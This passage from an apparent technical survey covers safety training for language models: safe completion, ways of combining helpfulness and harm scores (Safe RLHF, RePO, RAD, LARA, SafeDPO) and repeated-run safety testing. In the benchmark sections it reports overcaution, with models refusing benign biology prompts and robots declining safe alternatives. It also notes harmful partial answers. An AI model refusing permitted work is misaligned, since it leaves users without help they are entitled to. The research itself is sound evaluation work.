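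Unsafe responses also became less harmful, as the graded penalty should encourage. Yuan and colleagues gave the models 620 prompts related to biological risks and had another model rate the severity of each unsafe response. It rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### Where safe completion falls short

OpenAI's policy still takes the request into account. If a user states a harmful purpose, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even information that would otherwise be allowed. Two users who ask for the same general facts can therefore be treated differently by design.

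A more serious problem is that general answers are not always safe. Uppaal and colleagues, who built a benchmark of matched prompts, sorted responses to ambiguous requests by the kind of help they gave. Averaged over 20 models, 58.14% of the high-level answers that stayed on the risky topic were unsafe, compared with 52.06% of direct answers. An answer without step-by-step instructions can still explain a mechanism or point out a weak spot. Responses that changed the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe 18.65% of the time. Each model's own behaviour determined which kind of answer a prompt got, so the high-level answers may have gone mostly to the riskiest prompts. Even so, the gap of nearly 40 points is a good reason for developers to reward responses that switch to a safer task over those that only leave out detail.

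Uppaal and colleagues also examined why models gave unsafe responses. They gave each ambiguous prompt that a model had answered unsafely to the same model again, without the earlier response, and asked whether a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal would be appropriate. GPT-5.4, which they describe as trained for safe completion, more often than not identified that the prompt called for limits, but had failed to keep to them when writing its response. More training in recognising risky requests would do little to prevent such failures.

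The method has also drawn public criticism. Booth (2025) reported in *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put 120 prompts to GPT-5 and GPT-4o and counted 63 harmful responses from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. Futurism reported that GPT-5 gave tips on hiding an eating disorder where GPT-4o had refused. The center blames safe completion, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025).

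The test can't establish that, because the two models differ in much more than their safety training. It does show that OpenAI's comparison with o3 doesn't settle how GPT-5 compares with every earlier model, particularly on subjects like self-harm, where even a partial answer can do damage. OpenAI replied that the test missed improvements the company made in early October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the October version resisted more attempts to get around its safeguards. On prompts about non-violent crime, for instance, the share of responses that were not unsafe rose from 92.6% to 95.7%.

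Safe completion has been harder to achieve when prompts contain more than text. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models on prompts that combine images with text. The GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completion, averaging 7.9%. Its smallest member, GPT-5-Nano, reached 12.9% but was the least stable under slight changes to the inputs.

*SayDo* (2026) found a similar difficulty with robots. Models controlled a robot in scenes that sometimes offered a safe way to finish a hazardous task. When there was one, they took it in 55% of cases if they had to respond once, but in only 29% if they acted step by step and saw the result of each action. OpenAI's GPT models declined 84% of the step-by-step cases that had a safe alternative. Safe completion is meant to replace this kind of refusal, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of any training method.

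The habit also persists in text. In *RefusalBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of benign biology prompts and 51.9% of borderline ones. A well-calibrated model would refuse benign prompts less often than borderline ones. The test covers only the finished model, so the fault could lie in the safety training, another stage or how the model judges biology in particular.

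## Balancing the safety and helpfulness scores during training

Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, so a developer with separate scores for helpfulness and safety has to combine them. OpenAI's rule-based rewards add the two scores, and its safe-completion training multiplies them. Other developers have switched from one score to the other, given safety a fixed weight, or adjusted the weight during training until the model met a limit on harm. The choice of method affects consistency as well as average safety, because some methods let a very safe response to one prompt make up for an unsafe response to another.

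### Switching between two reward models

For *Llama 2*, Meta trained one reward model on helpfulness and another on safety because it suspected that the tension between the two aims would confuse a single model. The split improved accuracy only modestly. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model's scores matched labellers' preferences 64.5% of the time, against 62.8% for the helpfulness model. The gap was wider on pairs where labellers thought one response was significantly better (94.3% against 89.9%).

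During reinforcement learning, each response received one of the two scores:

$$R_c(g\mid p)=\begin{cases}R_s(g\mid p) & \text{if } p \text{ has a safety tag or } R_s(g\mid p)<0.15\\[2pt] R_h(g\mid p) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g$ is the response, $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ is the helpfulness score. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Meta put the safety tag on training prompts that might draw unsafe responses.

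On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the responses that scored below the threshold of 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. When an unsafe response to an untagged prompt scores above the threshold, only its helpfulness score counts.

Switching between the two scores also makes the reward jump. Meta converted each score $s$ to $\log(s/(1-s))$ and then standardised the results. If a response to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.14, its reward before standardisation is −1.8. A nearly identical response with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets +2.2.

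The tag can cause a similar jump between prompts. If one wording of a request has the tag and another doesn't, the model trains on a safety score for the first and usually on a helpfulness score for the second, so it may learn to treat them differently. On tagged prompts, a safe and informative response gets a higher reward than a bare refusal only if the safety model scores it higher.

### Fixed weights

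A smoother method is to subtract a weighted cost from the helpfulness score. Dai and colleagues tested this as an alternative to their own method, using the reward

$$R_\nu(y,x)=R(y,x)-\nu\,C(y,x)$$

where $R$ is the helpfulness score, $C$ is the cost and $\nu$ is the weight. Some invented scores for three responses to a dangerous request show how much depends on the weight:

| Response | $R$ | $C$ | $\nu=0.01$ | $\nu=1$ | $\nu=10$ |
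|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 4 | 3 | 3.97 | 1 | −26 |
| Safe advice | 2 | −4 | 2.04 | 6 | 42 |
| Bare refusal | −3 | −5 | −2.95 | 2 | 47 |

With the smallest weight on cost, the dangerous instructions get the highest combined score. With the largest, the bare refusal scores higher than the safe advice because its cost is one point lower, although both are safe.

Dai and colleagues tried seven weights in training: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They had GPT-4 compare each resulting model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B, the model they had started from. Weights of 0.5 and below improved helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than the adaptive method did.

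A weighted sum can also let a very high score on one quality cancel out a poor score on the other within a single response, a weakness that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Applied to helpfulness and harmlessness, their example compares two responses by their chances of beating a reference response on each quality. The first has a 90% chance on both, while the second has a 99% chance on helpfulness and 45% on harmlessness. In Bradley-Terry scores, the first gets 2.20 + 2.20 and the second gets 4.60 − 0.20. Both add up to about 4.4, so training does not favour the response that is good in both respects.

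Their remedy is to transform each score before adding:

$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on quality $i$. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum represents the chance that the response is good on every quality. This chance is 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second. With a KL weight of 1, training now favours the first by a factor of 1.8. This is similar to the product of scores in safe-completion training.

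The transformation also limits the reward for improving a response that already scores well. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the response's probability by 10 under the raw score, but by only 1.01 under the transformed one. This should reduce the incentive to pursue tiny gains that the reward model can't measure reliably.

Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness and about the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores as the reference for helpfulness. The transformed scores gave better results than the raw ones at every KL weight they tried, when measured with a separate evaluator model. But the multiplication assumes that people judge the two qualities independently. That is doubtful for datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF, where labellers' views of safety seem to affect their helpfulness rankings. The experiments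 also used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and reward models with only 220 million parameters.

### A weight that adapts to the model

Safe RLHF, the method Dai and colleagues favoured, sets a limit on average cost and lets training find the weight. It maximises the average helpfulness score $\mathcal J_R=\mathbb E[R]$ while keeping $\mathcal J_C=\mathbb E[C]+d$ at or below zero. The number $d$ is a margin: with $d=3$, the average cost must be −3 or lower. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimising under a constraint, turns this into

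$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-\mathcal J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal J_C(\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters and $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current weight on harm.

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the language model to increase helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times cost, much as with a fixed weight. The second adjusts the multiplier according to a running average of recent costs:

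$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\mathcal J_C(\theta_k)$$

In the third round, Dai and colleagues used a margin of 3 and an $\alpha$ of 0.04, and started $\lambda$ at 1. If the average cost were +2, $\mathcal J_C$ would be 5 and $\ln\lambda$ would rise by 0.2, taking $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.22. If the average cost were −8, $\mathcal J_C$ would be −5 and $\lambda$ would fall from 1 to 0.82. The weight grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the more common version, which changes $\lambda$ itself in proportion to the violation and sets it to zero if it would become negative.

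Dai and colleagues also divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 1, helpfulness and cost each have half the weight, and when $\lambda$ is 3, cost has three quarters. A large multiplier therefore shifts the balance without making the updates larger.

The three rounds of training that cut harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45% also improved helpfulness. People compared responses in pairs, and in the Elo ratings calculated from these comparisons, the final model scored 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. Those gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. The model was already safe enough in the third round, and most of the further gain was in helpfulness. This fits with a falling multiplier, which should allow training to focus more on helpfulness.

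We can't attribute all of this to the multiplier, since each round also brought new prompts and labels. The comparison with fixed weights isolates its effect better, but in theory a fixed weight could do as well. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best possible model under a limit on average cost is also the best possible model for one particular fixed weight, provided that some model can meet the limit with room to spare. Perhaps none of the seven weights was close enough to the right one (Dai and colleagues tried nothing between 2 and 5), or perhaps training benefits from a weight that changes along the way. Either way, the multiplier lets developers avoid training a new model for each weight they want to try.

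A limit on harm does not directly limit over-refusal. The helpfulness score should discourage needless refusals, but only if it is accurate on harmless prompts that look harmful. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, sets one limit on harmful help in response to harmful prompts and another on refusals of harmless ones, each with its own multiplier. The training data determines whether each prompt counts as harmful or harmless. The scorer rates only the response, because a scorer that also rated the prompt would flag too many harmless requests and push the model towards refusing everything.

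### When a safe average hides an unsafe response

Dai and colleagues began with a stricter, per-prompt constraint, which requires $C(y,x)\le 0$ for every prompt $x$ and every response $y$ that the model might give. Reinforcement learning has no simple way to guarantee this, so they replaced it with the limit on the average, an expected constraint.

Limiting the average cost can leave safety behaviour inconsistent, because very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. In their two-prompt example, the costs are −10 and +5, so the average of −2.5 meets the limit of zero. The multiplier then falls, and training puts less weight on safety even though one response is unsafe.

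A stricter limit on the average cost doesn't necessarily help. If the limit were −3, the model could meet it by lowering the first cost from −10 to −11, since $(-11+5)/2=-3$, and leaving the unsafe response unchanged. The two prompts might be two wordings of the same request, one of which draws a firm refusal and the other usable instructions. A constraint on expected cost doesn't distinguish this model from one that answers both wordings at a cost of −3.

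Peng and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs in practice. They started with a model that gave unsafe responses to nearly half the prompts even though its average cost was below zero. Further training under the expected constraint did not make it safer, but training with their method reduced the number of unsafe responses.

### Penalising only the unsafe responses

Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces each cost with its positive part, $\{C\}^+=\max(C,0)$. The objective becomes

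$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;-\mathbb E[R(x,y)]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\{C(x,y)\}^+\big]$$

In the two-prompt example, the costs of −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Making the first response safer doesn't change this average, so the model can reduce the penalty only by making the second safer. The average reaches zero only when no response has a positive cost.

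In each training batch, RePO separates responses by the sign of their cost. It uses only helpfulness to update on safe responses, and both helpfulness and cost to update on unsafe ones, with $\lambda$ as the weight on cost. After each batch, $\lambda$ grows by an amount proportional to the average positive cost, up to a fixed maximum. Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, it never falls, so a run of safe batches doesn't relax the penalty on the next unsafe response. The maximum keeps training manageable, but it also means that a large enough gain in helpfulness could still outweigh some harm.

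Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages of DPO. These are the results for Alpaca-7B:

| Model | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

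The Safe RLHF model shows compensation clearly. Its average cost was far below zero, yet the cost model still classed 9.42% of its responses as unsafe. RePO reduced that share to 3.92%. Compared with the starting model, RePO also raised the average helpfulness score by 1.01 points, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71.

The cost model that judged these responses also supplied the cost during RePO's training, so the third column may overstate RePO's safety. GPT-4, a more independent judge, also ranked RePO first, by a wider margin. But it classed 28% of RePO's responses as unsafe and ranked Safe RLHF and SACPO in the opposite order. It mostly judged responses to different prompts, so the columns differ partly because of the prompts and partly because of the judge.

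Another flaw in the Alpaca-7B comparison is that Peng and colleagues used Safe RLHF and SACPO models that other teams had trained and released, so the training data and settings may have differed. A second comparison is fairer because they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model themselves with all three methods. The cost model classed 91.46% of RePO's responses as safe, compared with 76.74% for Safe RLHF. GPT-4's figures were 68.60% and 45.91%. These results support the claim that penalising only positive costs makes more responses safe. The experiments did not measure whether it also makes a model treat two wordings of a request alike.

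### Constraining the whole range of costs

RePO treats all costs below zero alike. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, March 2026) instead proposes comparing the full range of a model's costs with that of a reference model, usually the one from which training started. The method is called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD).

RAD works with quantiles. The 0.9 quantile of a model's costs, for example, is the value that 90% of its responses do not exceed. One model has stochastically smaller costs than another if its cost is no higher at any quantile. This is a stricter condition than a lower average, because it covers the best responses, the worst ones and everything in between. Training can't easily enforce the condition directly, so RAD requires the following quantity to reach a target $\kappa$:

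$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

Here $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_\theta(q)$ are the costs of the reference and trained models at quantile $q$, and $w(q)$ is the weight on that quantile. The plus sign means that a quantile where the trained model is worse counts as zero.

With equal weights, this allows a new kind of compensation. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have a cost of −5 and the other half have a cost of +5. A trained model could lower the first half to −25 and leave the second half at +5. The improvements of 20 and 0 average 10, which meets the researchers' target of 10. The model would still meet the target if the second half rose to +8, because the formula ignores the deterioration. Chittepu and colleagues state in their proof that the promised reduction in risk holds in full only if the trained model is no worse than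 the reference model at any quantile. They say that such reversals usually shrink towards zero as training proceeds.

Other weights direct training towards the worst responses. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst part of a distribution, here the worst 10%. If nine responses each have a cost of −12 and a tenth has a cost of +8, the average cost is −10 but the CVaR is +8. Under CVaR weights, the model in the previous example would move towards the target only by improving its most harmful responses.

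The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF under a matching limit. Their cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, up from 55% before safety training. They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful requests not used in training, and had GPT-4o-mini pick the less harmful of two responses. The last two columns show how often RAD beat Safe RLHF and how often it lost. The rest were ties.

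| RAD weighting | Safe responses | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
| Around the 0.9 quantile | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% ± 10.6 | 31.8% ± 9.7 |
| Worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 24.9% ± 6.6 |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% ± 2.8 | 28.9% ± 13.4 |
| Wang | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% ± 1.7 | 25.5% ± 8.1 |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 20.7% ± 2.7 |
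| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 19.9% ± 2.2 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three training runs. The last four weightings cover the full range but give high costs more weight.

CVaR did best on the familiar prompts, where 97% of its responses were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but the reward model rated its responses as less helpful than Safe RLHF's. On HarmBench, the power weighting had the clearest lead, at about ten points. CVaR's lead was under four points, which is smaller than the variation between runs. The equal weighting did no better than Safe RLHF on either test, which suggests that the benefit comes from attention to the worst responses and not from comparing distributions as such. These results are encouraging but far from settled, because each weighting had only three runs.

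RAD pools the costs of all prompts before comparing them, so it doesn't track which prompt produced a high cost. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, by Liu, Wu and colleagues (September 2026), instead applies CVaR to each prompt separately. The method samples several responses to a prompt and trains on the worst fraction of them, judged by a single reward score. This is more relevant to flips between repeated runs, because a good response can't offset a bad one to the same prompt. But the method then averages the results across prompts, so good results on one wording can still offset bad results on another.

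The method also lets a user choose the fraction when the model is in use. A medical service might choose a small fraction to guard against rare failures, while a creative-writing tool might choose a larger one. Liu and colleagues tested the method on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters and found that a single adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for each level of risk. Setting the level through the model's parameters was more reliable than stating it in the prompt.

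### Constraints without full reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF must keep several large models in memory at once, and its training can be unstable. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) therefore combined DPO with an adjustable multiplier in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. They report higher rewards than a Safe RLHF approach under the same safety constraint. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists their method alongside SACPO and SafeDPO, which is simpler still.

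SafeDPO changes the training pairs. As *BSO* (2026) explains, it starts with helpfulness preferences and safe or unsafe labels. If labellers preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, SafeDPO reverses the pair. In the serial-killer example, response B won on helpfulness, but SafeDPO would make the refusal, response A, the preferred one. The loss also includes a margin on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, to push the two further apart. *BSO* notes that this margin is a practical addition that does not follow from the original constrained objective. SafeDPO is simple to run, but the loss is calculated separately for each pair, and no step checks whether the finished model meets a limit on harm.

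Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA) leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest value of $r-\lambda c$, the helpfulness score minus the weighted cost. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost of the ideal policy never rises as $\lambda$ increases. A developer can therefore find the right weight by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, raising $\lambda$ if the average cost on a small set of prompts is above the safety limit and lowering it if the cost is below the limit. Changing the limit requires a new search but no retraining.

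On Llama-3.2-3B, the search selected a weight of 0.6. Smaller weights exceeded the cost limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. The reward and cost models rated LARA's responses as more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF had the best balance of all the methods tested. LARA also shares Safe RLHF's weakness because its limit applies to the average cost.

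### What the guarantees depend on

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses the risk that an average cost measured on a limited number of prompts may be low by luck. Its method, HC-RLHF, reserves some data for a final safety test and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. For example, a model with a measured average of −1 fails if the bound is +0.4 but passes if it is −0.2. This makes the average more trustworthy, but a model can still pass while some of its responses are unsafe.

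A confidence bound also can't correct errors in the cost model. All these methods rely on learned scores or on labels, and Dai and colleagues' cost model gave about 15% of responses a cost with the wrong sign. RePO is especially vulnerable to such errors because it doesn't penalise an unsafe response with a cost of −0.1, whereas Safe RLHF would still reward lowering that cost. However, the RePO models had average costs well below zero, so most of their responses were probably not this close to zero.

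An experiment with LARA shows how hard it can be to tell whether a cost model is right. When Chittepu and colleagues changed the weight on cost, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores from their specialist reward and cost models changed a lot, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same responses changed little. The researchers point out that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialist models, so it may have been rating overall quality. That is plausible, but the specialist models and LARA's own scorers were trained on similar data and may share biases that have little to do with harm. Human labels on a sample of the responses would help to decide between the two explanations.

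The guarantees also cover only prompts like those used in training or calibration. RePO constrains every response, but only for prompts from its training set, and neither Safe RLHF nor RePO includes a term for rewordings outside the training set. For LARA, Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating the weight on many random resamples of the calibration prompts and using one of the higher values, as a precaution in case those prompts don't match real use. They present this as a rule of thumb, without a proof.

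It is also unclear how these methods would behave with larger models. The experiments with Safe RLHF, RePO, RAD and LARA all used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most used 3 or 7 billion. A larger model might generalise better from one wording to another, which would leave less for a per-prompt constraint to fix. It might also be better at finding responses that a small cost model misjudges.

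A developer who wants the model to make the same decision however a request is worded could put several versions of each request into the training set and penalise the model according to the most harmful response in the group. In the example with costs of −10 and +5, the group's cost would be +5, and a firmer refusal would not reduce it.

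## Testing the same prompt many times

Suppose a developer tests two models on 1,000 harmful prompts and runs each prompt once. Model A has a 5% chance of giving an unsafe response to each prompt. Model B always gives an unsafe response to 50 of the prompts and never to the other 950. Both models fail about 5% of the time, so the developer can't distinguish them with this test.

Running each prompt ten times would distinguish the two models. The chance that model A fails at least once in ten runs of a prompt is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, so the developer would see it fail on about 400 prompts. Model B would still fail on 50.

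### Variation within and between prompts

Let $p_i$ be the chance of an unsafe response to prompt $i$, and score each response $s$ as 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The variance of the scores then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\mathbb E\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]+\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The first part is the variation between runs of the same prompt, and the second is the variation between prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this standard result to tests of language models. The two example models have the same total:

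| Model | Within prompts | Between prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| B | 0 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

Someone who wants harmful content from model A can get it by repeating any prompt enough times. After 14 attempts, the chance of at least one unsafe response is above 50%. With model B, repeating a request never produces an unsafe response on 950 of the prompts, but the other 50 produce one on the first attempt.

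Model B is easier to fix because its failures are reproducible. Developers can look for a common cause of the 50 failures, such as a gap in the safety data, and check whether a change removes them. With model A, if they retrain on the prompts that failed in a single run and test those prompts once more, about 95% will pass even if the retraining did nothing. Model A needs a change that affects every prompt, such as training on the worst of several responses.

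Real models fall somewhere between models A and B. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) ran language-model agents through aircraft emergencies three times each. When GPT-5.6-sol failed an item, it failed the same item in at least one of the other two runs 64.7% of the time. The figure would be about 10% for model A and 100% for model B. This recurrence rate means little without the overall failure rate. Although 64.7% seems closer to model B, a model with a 41% chance of failing each item in each run would give the same result. The failures include missed goals as well as broken safety rules.

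Lowering the temperature can turn variation within prompts into variation between prompts. In the simplest case of Miller's argument, the first token determines whether the model refuses. At temperature zero, the model would then always refuse a prompt that it refuses 60% of the time at normal temperature, and never refuse one that it refuses 40% of the time. Repeated runs would agree, but the model wouldn't necessarily be safer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar shift on a programming test. Most of the variation was within questions at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

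### Twenty runs of 876 prompts

Larsen's study of flips, from December 2025, also measured how stable the decision on each prompt was. The four models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the prompts came from BeaverTails. The 20 runs of each prompt combined five seeds with four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), which gave 70,080 responses in all. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For each prompt, Larsen then calculated a Safety Stability Index:

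$$\mathrm{SSI}=\frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of responses with label $c$, and $N$ is the number of runs. One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Twenty refusals or twenty harmful answers would both give an index of 1, because the index measures consistency and not safety. This is why model B would score 1 and model A only about 0.95.

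At least one flip occurred on 18.3% of prompts for Gemma 3 12B and on 26 to 28% for the other three models. Most of these prompts still had a clear majority label, and only 6.7 to 12.0% of all prompts had an index below 0.8, Larsen's threshold for instability. Many flips were between a refusal and a partial answer. The average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when he counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8% when he counted them as compliance.

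Higher temperatures made decisions less stable. Over five runs at temperature 0, decisions flipped on 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, they flipped on 12.6% to 23.6%.

The index differed much more between self-harm and copyright requests than between temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 0.990 on the self-harm requests and 0.568 on the 112 copyright requests. The model's compliance rate was 45.9% on copyright requests and 5.9% on all prompts together. Since 45.9% of 112 and 5.9% of 876 are both about 52, copyright seems to account for nearly all of this model's full compliance. Much of the inconsistency came from requests for song lyrics and book passages, so the headline flip rate alone could give an exaggerated impression of how inconsistent the model is on weapons and violence.

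### Stress testing with up to 100 runs

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows an idea from electronics, where engineers run components under heat or vibration to make faults appear sooner. It stresses a language model by repeating prompts and raising the sampling temperature.

In the study's first phase, Broadwater ran a small Gemma model repeatedly to find suitable settings. Its failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0. The second phase tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) on 90 new prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. Each model answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

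With three runs, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. With 100 runs, their estimated failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had instructions to fail any response to a harmful request that lacked an explicit refusal, even if the response only suggested a safer alternative. A good safe completion could therefore count as a failure. Incoherent text counted too. Here are the rates at temperature zero under three definitions:

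| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% |

The first row is the closest measure of unsafe compliance. Gemma does worse than GPT-OSS in every row, but the ratio of their rates varies from 2.5 to 11.

Broadwater concludes that a few runs per prompt can hide large differences between models. That is true of prompts that fail only occasionally, but it doesn't explain the gap between the benchmark scores and the failure rates, because more runs make an average more precise without changing its expected value. The benchmark gave 1 point for a safe response, half a point for a missing refusal and 0 for other failures. Applying this rule to the labels from the 100 runs gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS,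 well below the published scores. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so the labelling probably differed between the two tests.

For all four models, the extra runs lowered the share of prompts with no failures. This would be expected of any model whose responses vary, since each additional run is another chance to fail.

### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the variation

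Batching is one reason a model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature zero. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then differ too. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12 to 58% of responses at temperature zero were identical from run to run, and the refusal label flipped in 1.0 to 4.3% of cases. The flips went in both directions and almost cancelled out in the average.

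Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching affects safety more than other behaviour. In three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, changing the batch conditions altered 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels, which came from knowledge and reasoning questions.

Most of that apparent weakness specific to safety disappeared on inspection. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Many of the rest were reworded refusals that the automatic scorer had misclassified. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, close to the original figure for capability. A larger test with 15 models also found no general difference, with safety labels changing 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The rate for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%. It was highest in models whose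 text changed most between batch conditions, so a developer can use changes in the text as an easily measured warning sign.

Kadadekar also reran 55 cases where the label had changed before. With standard serving software, the label changed again in 22 of them. With a version designed to give the same result for any batch size, it changed in none, which is strong evidence that the arithmetic caused those 22 changes. The tests covered only small models and one combination of software and chip, and only one person reviewed the labels.

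Batching therefore seems to be a minor source of unsafe responses, but a safety test should still use the same software and batch settings as the finished service. Some responses also flip between safe and unsafe when nothing is changed, so any test of rewording should compare its flip rate with that baseline.

### How many runs to make

Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt. He treated the most common label over all 20 runs as the correct one and checked how often smaller samples agreed with it. One run agreed 92.4% of the time, three runs 95.0% and ten runs 97.8%. At a fixed temperature, a single run agreed with the majority label from five runs between 94.2% and 97.7% of the time.

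Three runs are reasonable for finding a model's usual decision, but they are far too few for finding rare failures. A prompt with 17 refusals and 3 harmful answers counts as a refusal under the majority rule. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure on a prompt with failure rate $p$, a tester needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

runs, rounded up. That is 59 runs if the prompt fails 5% of the time, 299 if it fails 1% of the time and 2,995 if it fails 0.1% of the time. The same reasoning shows how little a clean record can prove. Three safe responses in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 63%. Twenty in a row still allow a rate of 14%.

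Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, went much further and ran 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each at a temperature of 1.0. They compared the results with a single run at temperature zero:

| Model | Requests with a harmful response in one run | Requests with at least one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
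| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the higher temperature, but the models' ranking also changed. Llama gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen at first, and to more after about 1,000 runs. Few users will ask the same thing 1,000 times, but a popular service may well receive a common request that often.

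If the aim is a precise average, new prompts are usually a better use of the budget than more runs. For $n$ prompts with $K$ runs each, Miller's formula gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\mathbb E[p_i(1-p_i)]/K}{n}}$$

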